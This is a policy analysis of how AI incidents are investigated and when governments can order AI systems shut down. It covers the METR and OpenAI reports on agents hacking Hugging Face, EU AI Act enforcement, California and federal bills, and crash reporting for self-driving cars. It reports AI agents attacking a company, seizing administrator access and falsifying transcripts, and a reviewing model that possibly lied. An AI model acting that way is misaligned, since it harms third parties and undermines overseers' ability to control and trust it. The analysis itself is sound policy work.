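| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 attacked | Investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and judged that they had the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity | Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity |
| The main motive was to learn about the scoring | Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions | An AI model sorted the motives, and METR had no time to check its work carefully |
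| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | A search of all the transcripts found only weak examples | The search could have missed a few serious cases |
| No agent alerted a person | A search found between three and six agents that considered it | An AI model carried out this search too |

The evidence on motives also comes from the agents' written reasoning, and Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its decision.

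 Without the main model, METR also couldn't rerun the attack with one factor changed to see whether the agents would still have joined.

METR had so much material to review that it had to rely on AI for most of the reading. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, apparently all as small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board significantly, but a copy made before then would have removed the doubt.

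### Who should investigate?

The company knows its system best and holds nearly all the evidence, so it is the natural investigator for ordinary faults. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* aims to explain what the agents did and why the safeguards failed. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37 pages cover the events before and after the attack, while the outside investigators' 91 pages focus on one week.

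METR's terms excluded the safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. This left OpenAI to judge whether the safeguards it had built were adequate, a question central to California's lawsuit over the incident.

A contracted evaluator has expertise and some independence from the company, but depends on the company to invite it back. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR could say whether the removals mattered. METR admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

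Readers who commented on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong were harsher. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. Denying the report any independence goes too far, since METR published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, and OpenAI twice supplied more data to fill gaps. But the commenter is right to object to the arrangement, because a company with more to hide could decline to invite anyone.

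The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without being invited and can compel companies to hand over evidence. It doesn't regulate airlines or fine them, and US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which separates finding the cause from deciding who pays. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy piece from Secure AI Now, instead takes nuclear power as its model, where an independent regulator can inspect facilities and see proprietary information. Inspection might prevent more accidents, but staff may be less candid with a body that can also punish their employer.

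An investigator modeled on the NTSB seems the best choice for a serious incident in which the company's own safeguards are in doubt. It could hire evaluators such as METR for their expertise. Cost is not a major obstacle, since ten investigations a year, each with a computing bill the size of METR's, would cost about $4 million plus staff. The investigator would need the power to order that evidence be copied immediately, and it would need a model from a different developer to help read that evidence. It would also need supervised access to the model that failed, even if the company had cut off access to it.

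## When may a government order an AI system shut down?

When an AI system fails, the company that runs it usually decides whether to keep it running. It has to decide long before investigators establish the cause, which can take months. The EU AI Act lets authorities overrule the company in some cases. As of early December 2026, California and the US Congress were considering similar powers over frontier models, but neither had passed any.

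### Companies must act before the authority does

If a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system doesn't conform to the EU AI Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform its customers. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems already in use, such as those in hospitals.

Under Article 26(5), the hospital itself must suspend use of an AI system if it has reason to suspect that the system presents a risk, even if the system meets the Act's requirements. Under EU product law, a product presents a risk if it could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use. The AI Act extends this to fundamental rights. The hospital might therefore have to switch off a triage tool that the company still considers fully compliant. It does not need proof of danger or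 anyone's permission to do so.

Both duties require an organisation to stop something it profits from or depends on. But a company that ignored complaints from forty hospitals couldn't defend itself by saying it had never believed them, because its duty applies once it has reason to consider the system faulty.

### Fifteen working days

If the company does too little, the national *market surveillance authority*, which enforces product rules, can intervene under Article 79. The usual procedure has five steps.

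1. The authority has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk. An incident report or a series of complaints could provide this.
2. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. Article 79 sets no deadline for this step.
3. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It chooses the time limit, which can't exceed 15 working days.
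4. If the company still doesn't do enough, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
5. Other member states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. If somebody does, the Commission decides.

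If the evaluation takes four weeks and the company uses all 15 working days, seven weeks pass between the first suspicion and a ban. That is tolerable for a hiring tool with poor documentation but far too slow for a triage tool that is misranking patients. The EU's general market surveillance rules provide a faster route for serious risks. An authority must either prohibit the product's sale or, if nothing else would remove the danger, have it withdrawn or recalled.

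The company is entitled to written reasons and normally has at least ten working days to comment before the authority decides. In an urgent case the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The company can also challenge the order under national law.

Article 82 lets the authority require measures that remove the risk when a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous. This may be the more useful power for now, because most of the requirements for listed uses don't apply yet, so an authority would find few breaches.

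### A request backed by a fine

The Commission has its own power over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since August 2026. Under Article 93 it may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

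The Commission must evaluate the model and have a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU before it can request measures to reduce that risk. For a withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for these harsher measures, since EU law requires them to be proportionate.

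The AI Office may talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. These talks could produce a quick agreement or let a reluctant provider delay for several weeks. The provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but it must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision.

Restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to models on the market. They do not clearly cover a training run like the one in which OpenAI's agent got online in September 2026, even though only the developer could stop it at that stage.

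### California's first attempt

According to LegiPlex, a database of legislation, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, SB 1047, would have required a developer to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a large model. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and any versions derived from it that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure.

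Under SB 1047, the developer, rather than any official, would have decided when to shut down a model, though the attorney general could have sued for an injunction if the developer broke the law. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the later SB 53.

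OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all publicly criticised the bill. Jackson reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that critics called it a threat to innovation and objected to its "technically infeasible requirements." Infeasibility was a strong objection to the shutdown duty in early versions of the bill, which seemed to cover copies that other people had downloaded. It was a much weaker objection to the final text, which covered only what the developer controlled. OpenAI can now stop its own research jobs with Control Room.

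Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because of its scope. He argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. These are reasonable criticisms of the bill's threshold, but they don't show that a developer should be free to train a model it can't stop. Even so, California dropped the shutdown duty. Jackson notes that a 2025 report for the state recommended keeping SB 1047's whistleblower protections but didn't mention a kill switch. SB 53 doesn't contain one either.

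### An order to officials, then a recommendation

After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order directs state agencies and doesn't require any AI company to build a shutdown mechanism. It speeds up two new laws on auditors and calls for recommendations on further laws. Five days after signing it, Newsom named four outside experts to advise on these. The proposals under consideration included an emergency shutoff and independent inspectors based inside frontier companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

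The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state could use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

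Allowing a shutdown order only after a company refuses to act keeps the state out of emergencies that the company is already handling. But few companies would refuse outright. A company is more likely to say that it has the problem under control, and an official would then have to judge quickly whether that was true.

Verified shutdown protocols might prevent more harm than a government power to order shutdowns. In September, OpenAI wanted to stop its training run, but doing so took two and a half hours. A government order would not have stopped it any sooner, but a test beforehand might have revealed that the automatic stop didn't work. The report proposes requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models.

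Some of its other recommendations would help the state know when to act. Companies would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs keep working with them.

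None of this is law yet, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law." A bill would have to define what counts as an emergency, who signs the order, how long it lasts and how a company can challenge it. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the trade publication Bureau of AI, criticises both the Californian and the federal proposals for leaving triggers undefined. That criticism would be fair if it were aimed at a finished law, but it is a little early for a set of recommendations.

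### Anthropic's draft bill

In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy was preparing a kill switch bill, but senators didn't expect it or two other AI bills to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later Politico published a draft Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers that explained in much more detail how a government could block a model.

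Under the draft, independent evaluators would assess frontier developers and their models. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have to tell the US Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce would then have to present evidence to a federal court in Washington, where a judge would decide whether to issue a blocking order. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other federal department or agency could suspend the model.

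A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Officials would also have to show that the threat was imminent and that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports.

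The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). This omission would favour the developer in a close case, but it may matter less than it seems, since Commerce has to prove the danger before it can get any order.

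The draft would also override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is today. Such a law would very likely have blocked the shutdown power that California's experts recommended a month later.

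*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes advocates who said that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended most of the draft but said that the company would revise the part on state law to make clearer that states can regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. California could then require a shutdown switch, although it's less clear that the state could order a company to use it.

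### Three bills with fewer limits

By 4 December, three stronger proposals were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The original bill of July 2026 had sponsors from both parties and was meant to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, called the draft it was based on the best federal attempt so far, but wanted it to override less state law and give federal officials stronger powers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws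 in place. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

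Unless a law says otherwise, a company can challenge a federal agency's final decision in court. The judge usually asks whether the agency had adequate evidence and acted reasonably, and doesn't decide the technical questions from scratch. This default is the main contrast with Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What someone must show | Role of the courts | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
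| California's recommendation | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | The state | For a bill to settle | For a bill to settle | Would itself be state law |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce must prove the risk and that no alternative would work | A judge rules first, and the losing side can normally appeal | Overrides state frontier laws and bars state suspensions |
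| FRONTIER (revised) and SAFE AI | A dangerous model | The federal government | That the model is dangerous | Review after the decision, by default | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR | Release without approval, or a dangerous model | The federal government | The developer must win approval | Review after the decision, by default | Stronger state laws survive |

MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer and Anthropic's draft puts it on the government, so when the evidence is inconclusive, a model stays unreleased under MONITOR but stays in use under Anthropic's draft. California regulates driverless cars through permits, which is partly why it could take Waymo's cars off the freeways without asking a judge first. However, requiring approval before release doesn't by itself stop a model that escapes during training.

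### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Headlines suggested, roughly correctly, that under Anthropic's draft a model would have to endanger 50 lives before anyone could stop it. The threshold concerns potential harm, so nobody would have to die first. Cimino says that Anthropic took the figures directly from California law. SB 53 uses them to determine which dangers a developer must plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when a government may act, which makes them much more restrictive.

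A high threshold is reasonable because millions of people may depend on a model, officials will sometimes be wrong, and ordinary law already covers smaller harms. Cimino adds that the threshold wouldn't free companies from liability or take away the government's other tools, including its national security powers. But the claim about other tools is hard to reconcile with the clause that bars every other agency from suspending a model.

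A threshold based only on the size of the harm also gives odd results. A $1 billion threshold, for example, would cover a model with a 10% chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, but not a model with a 90% chance of enabling one that does $900 million.

- First model: 0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million of expected damage.
- Second model: 0.9 × $900 million = $810 million of expected damage.

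Commerce could seek an order against the first model but not the second, although the second is expected to do four times as much damage. Under a better rule, officials would consider probability and harm together, even if they could only estimate them roughly.

The requirement that the danger be imminent may be a bigger obstacle than the figures. After the Hugging Face break-in, Commerce could have argued that hundreds of agents that would attack a real company might soon do far more damage, but it would have struggled to say when. If officials wait until the date is clear, they may have only hours left to act, and an evaluator could still be within its 72-hour reporting window. By contrast, the EU's test for reducing a model's systemic risks requires a serious and substantiated concern but not an imminent catastrophe.

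### Should a judge decide first?

Anthropic wants a judge to approve a block because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. The company has some reason to worry, as it has been, in Hashim's description, the target of a "capricious executive branch." An official who can suspend a company's main product without a judge can also threaten to do so over something unrelated to safety, and the company might give in without going to court.

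Judges are independent, but they have no staff who can test a model. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to settle a technical dispute from scratch while the developer held most of the evidence. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and still couldn't answer every question about a single incident.

Cimino compares the proposal to urgent action on workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that those dangers are ordinary in size, whereas losing control of an advanced AI system could be permanent. Mowshowitz also notes that American officials can get a temporary court order in workplace cases before the employer has been heard. The order lasts at most five days. A court can therefore act quickly if the law is written to let it, and Cimino says this is what Anthropic wants.

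Mowshowitz would have the government shut the model down first and argue about it afterwards. Mowshowitz argues that the government already does this, citing its treatment of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but that it improvised and damaged relations with American allies. LawAI drew a similar lesson from the incident and called for a transparent and legally sound process. The critics and Anthropic all want a written procedure with a role for the courts, but they disagree about whether the model should keep running while the court decides.

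The best compromise seems to be to let an agency order a short suspension, which lapses unless a judge confirms it. Suppose a suspension costs users and the developer $7 million a day, and the feared attack would cost $2 billion. As with a safe mode, a suspension that prevents the attack is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds the cost divided by the harm, which is 0.35% for a one-day suspension.

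| Length of suspension | Cost | Worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $14 million | 0.7% |
| 7 days | $49 million | 2.5% |
| 90 days | $630 million | 31.5% |

An agency could reasonably order a two-day shutdown on weak evidence, while a three-month suspension would need much stronger evidence and a judge's approval. The short order should expire automatically, which also limits abuse if the agency can't issue the same order again. The two days are useful only if somebody spends them testing the model or correcting the fault, because otherwise the danger is unchanged when the order ends.

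### When the developer writes the rules

Anthropic drafted rules for blocking models like its own, and Mowshowitz thinks the company put its business interests first. Companies often suggest legislation, and lawmakers had asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill. A developer also knows things about its models that congressional staff don't. The draft includes some provisions that a company acting only to protect itself might have left out. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical, praises the draft's rules on company security and its handling of containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

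The rules on evaluators are harder to defend. The developer may pay its evaluator as long as this doesn't affect the evaluator's independence. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Mowshowitz adds that the government's only source of information from inside the lab would probably be an evaluator the lab chose. If that evaluator misses a danger or plays it down, Commerce may have nothing to take to the judge, wherever the threshold and the standard of proof are set.

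### The people who were using it

If the triage company had built its tool on another model, an order blocking that model could leave forty emergency departments without a ranking. Anthropic's draft is right to make the judge consider users, but how much they lose depends heavily on how the order is written. A judge could stop new customers from signing up, switch off only the dangerous function, or let hospitals go back to an earlier version of the model. EU authorities can already choose between withdrawing a system, which lets existing users keep it, and recalling it.

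These gentler orders work when the danger comes from what some users do with a model, but not when the model itself is out of control, because a copy that keeps running for hospitals may be as dangerous as any other. The hospitals then need a paper list, and the government needs to warn them, if it can, before the order takes effect. No order to the developer will stop copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

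## Have regulators been able to enforce these duties?

Most powers over frontier models are too new for any regulator to have tested them. The record is longer for cars, because American companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving to the road safety regulator NHTSA since 2021. One of the two best-documented cases ended in a suspended permit and three penalties. In the other, a company submitted its reports months late, and NHTSA has not yet announced a result.

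### Five days to report a crash

The duty to report crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which names 106 companies. It covers automated driving systems, which drive the car themselves at least some of the time, and "level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed while a person stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

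NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, has two main deadlines.

- **Within five days:** crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag opens. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needs towing.
- **By the 15th of the next month:** other crashes of automated driving systems, generally those with more than $1,000 of damage. A cheaper crash still counts if no other vehicle was involved or the automated car did the hitting.

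The five days start when the company has "notice", which the order defines broadly. A press article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it. The company therefore can't delay a report by saying it is still investigating.

Until 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about the worst crashes. Extending the deadline therefore seems reasonable. However, under the same amendment companies no longer have to report level 2 crashes that only leave a car needing a tow truck, and that requirement was more useful than the one-day deadline.

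Complying with the order costs little. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, which should take the whole industry 19,208 hours and cost it about $2.4 million in labour. When the agency asked for comments in 2026, most of the 14 responses supported keeping the order. One response, Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work. NHTSA kept the order unchanged.

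A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, the penalty for a single late report would take nearly 14 years to reach that maximum.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour.

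Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report. The form asked for a written description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video earlier that day, according to the agency's 2024 settlement with the company, *Consent Order*. Cruise omitted the dragging again in its ten-day report and first described it in an update on 3 November.

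The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, had less information. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) gives its account of events. A Cruise employee telephoned a commission analyst on 3 October and said that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The commission requested video two days later. On 11 October commission staff met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and learned that the DMV was trying to get a longer video. Cruise gave the commission the full recording on 19 October. Five days later the company wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators.

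The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on the day of the blog post, long before the company faced financial penalties. The main grounds in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car.

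| Authority | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Immediate suspension of driverless permits | October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Passenger permit suspended as a result of the DMV's decision | October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting | September 2024 |
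| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | November 2024 |

Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It did so in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it as long as the company keeps its promises.

Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. The commission asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full account. Cruise raised its offer to that total, $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum the commission could impose. NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise's passenger permit stayed suspended after the penalty.

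NHTSA's penalty may also have been close to the legal maximum. The one-day report stayed uncorrected for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23. If each day counts as a separate violation for each report, there were 54 violations. The maximum penalty for that many is about $1.5 million at the current rate, which is slightly higher than the rate at the time. The agency didn't explain how it arrived at its figure, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the legal maximum kept the penalty low more than any leniency at NHTSA did.

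The three payments totaled $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension was probably one of several reasons, since the business had also been losing billions of dollars.

NHTSA's extra reporting requirements may have been more useful to the public than the fine. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its vehicles' mileage by postcode area, its software updates, its known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge its own safety. Cruise also reviewed its old crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

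### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, whose driver assistance is in millions of cars. The agency had found that Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

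If a fault kept crash data from reaching the people who write the reports, Tesla could argue that it had no notice of those crashes. NHTSA's definition of notice may defeat that argument, because it includes information received "in any form", such as a signal from a vehicle. Unread data on Tesla's servers could therefore count as notice.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that October, lists more than 100 reports and asks when Tesla first had notice of each crash. NHTSA also asked about every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, and whether Tesla had finished searching its older data. It also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had read about in a newspaper.

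Tesla's answers to NHTSA's inquiry were due on 21 November 2025. According to CBT News, the inquiry was still open when Tesla asked for more time in another investigation, partly because it was dealing with several at once. NHTSA had announced no finding or penalty by early December 2026, more than 15 months after it opened the inquiry.

Late reports can delay the discovery of a defect. In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation into whether Tesla's system detects when glare or dust has blinded its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it 212 days later. The next day, it began developing an update to the part of the system that detects poor visibility. Tesla's analysis suggested the update might have affected three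 of the nine crashes. At least one crash in the investigation is on NHTSA's list of potentially late reports.

NHTSA believes that limitations in how Tesla stored and labelled its data could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. Unlike Cruise, which knew about the dragging and left it out, Tesla may not have known about some of its crashes, a problem that a fine for lying would not fix.

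### What the crash reports can show

The reports are good for finding individual defects. The agency learned of seven of the nine crashes in the camera investigation from the order's reports or the press, and of none from its older early-warning system. That system requires a report of a death only if someone has already claimed a defect, and it doesn't record whether automation was on.

The crash reports are much less useful for comparing companies, because the order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. If one company has 50 crashes in five million miles and another has 20 in one million, the second has fewer crashes but twice the crash rate. Companies also differ in how much they know. A robotaxi operator monitors its whole fleet, while the maker of a privately owned car may never hear about a crash unless the car sends data or the owner complains.

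Crash counts can also depend on definitions. Senator Markey's office notes in a letter about Tesla's safety claims that Tesla counts a crash only if its Full Self-Driving system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. The federal order uses 30 seconds. Tesla's figures therefore leave out crashes in which the driver took over ten seconds before impact. Some of those crashes will be the driver's fault, but the longer window lets an investigator decide.

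NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company can ask it to withhold three items that outsiders need to judge what went wrong: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The order covers only crashes, so it didn't require a report when Waymo's cars drove into a construction closure in November 2026 without hitting anything.

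### California's law has no public record yet

Frontier AI has no equivalent of these crash reports. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish an anonymised summary each year starting in January 2027. In early December 2026 there was no official count, so nobody outside the state government and the companies could tell how many incidents, if any, developers had reported.

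Some confidentiality makes sense, because a report may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed. But the state could publish the number of reports every month without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, so a smaller developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces none.

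Outsiders can more easily check another part of the law, which penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group could make its case because frameworks are public. Nobody could make a similar claim about a missing incident report unless someone leaked it or the incident had already become news.

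The most thorough outside assessment of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November (Ziosi et al., 2026). It describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks. The law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies check what they claim. The report calls the law a critical first step but lists basic choices California still faces, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports. It also says the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state needs these improvements to check companies' claims, but ten months after the law took effect, they were still mostly recommendations.

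### Older laws and the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials used powers that predate SB 53. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand from 15 states. In August, Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards."

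California had more leverage than most regulators. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, explains that Bonta had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta said he was also watching whether AI companies complied with state law on consumer protection, data security, privacy, antitrust and civil rights.

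California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its central allegation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and can argue that nobody had seen such an attack before. The state can reply that a test of hacking ability, run on about 1,200 agents, needed reliable containment whether or not anyone predicted the details.

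A case under older law avoids both the $1 million limit and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, which the break-in may not meet because nobody was hurt. But the first ruling on the merits could be years away, because a judge has to apply general rules to an unfamiliar kind of failure.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is taking a similar approach. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the commission was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

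The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. These powers are better suited to cases where a company promised customers safeguards it didn't have than to cases where it made no such promise and its AI agents harmed a stranger, although the commission could still argue that the practice was unfair.

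### The EU has powers but no fines yet

The EU AI Act has much larger penalties than any American law on frontier models. In most rows of the table, the maximum penalty is the fixed sum or the share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is usually the lower of the two.

| Duties | Apply from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 for the original list | €35 million or 7% |
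| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as triage | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

Giving an authority false or misleading information about a high-risk system can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%.

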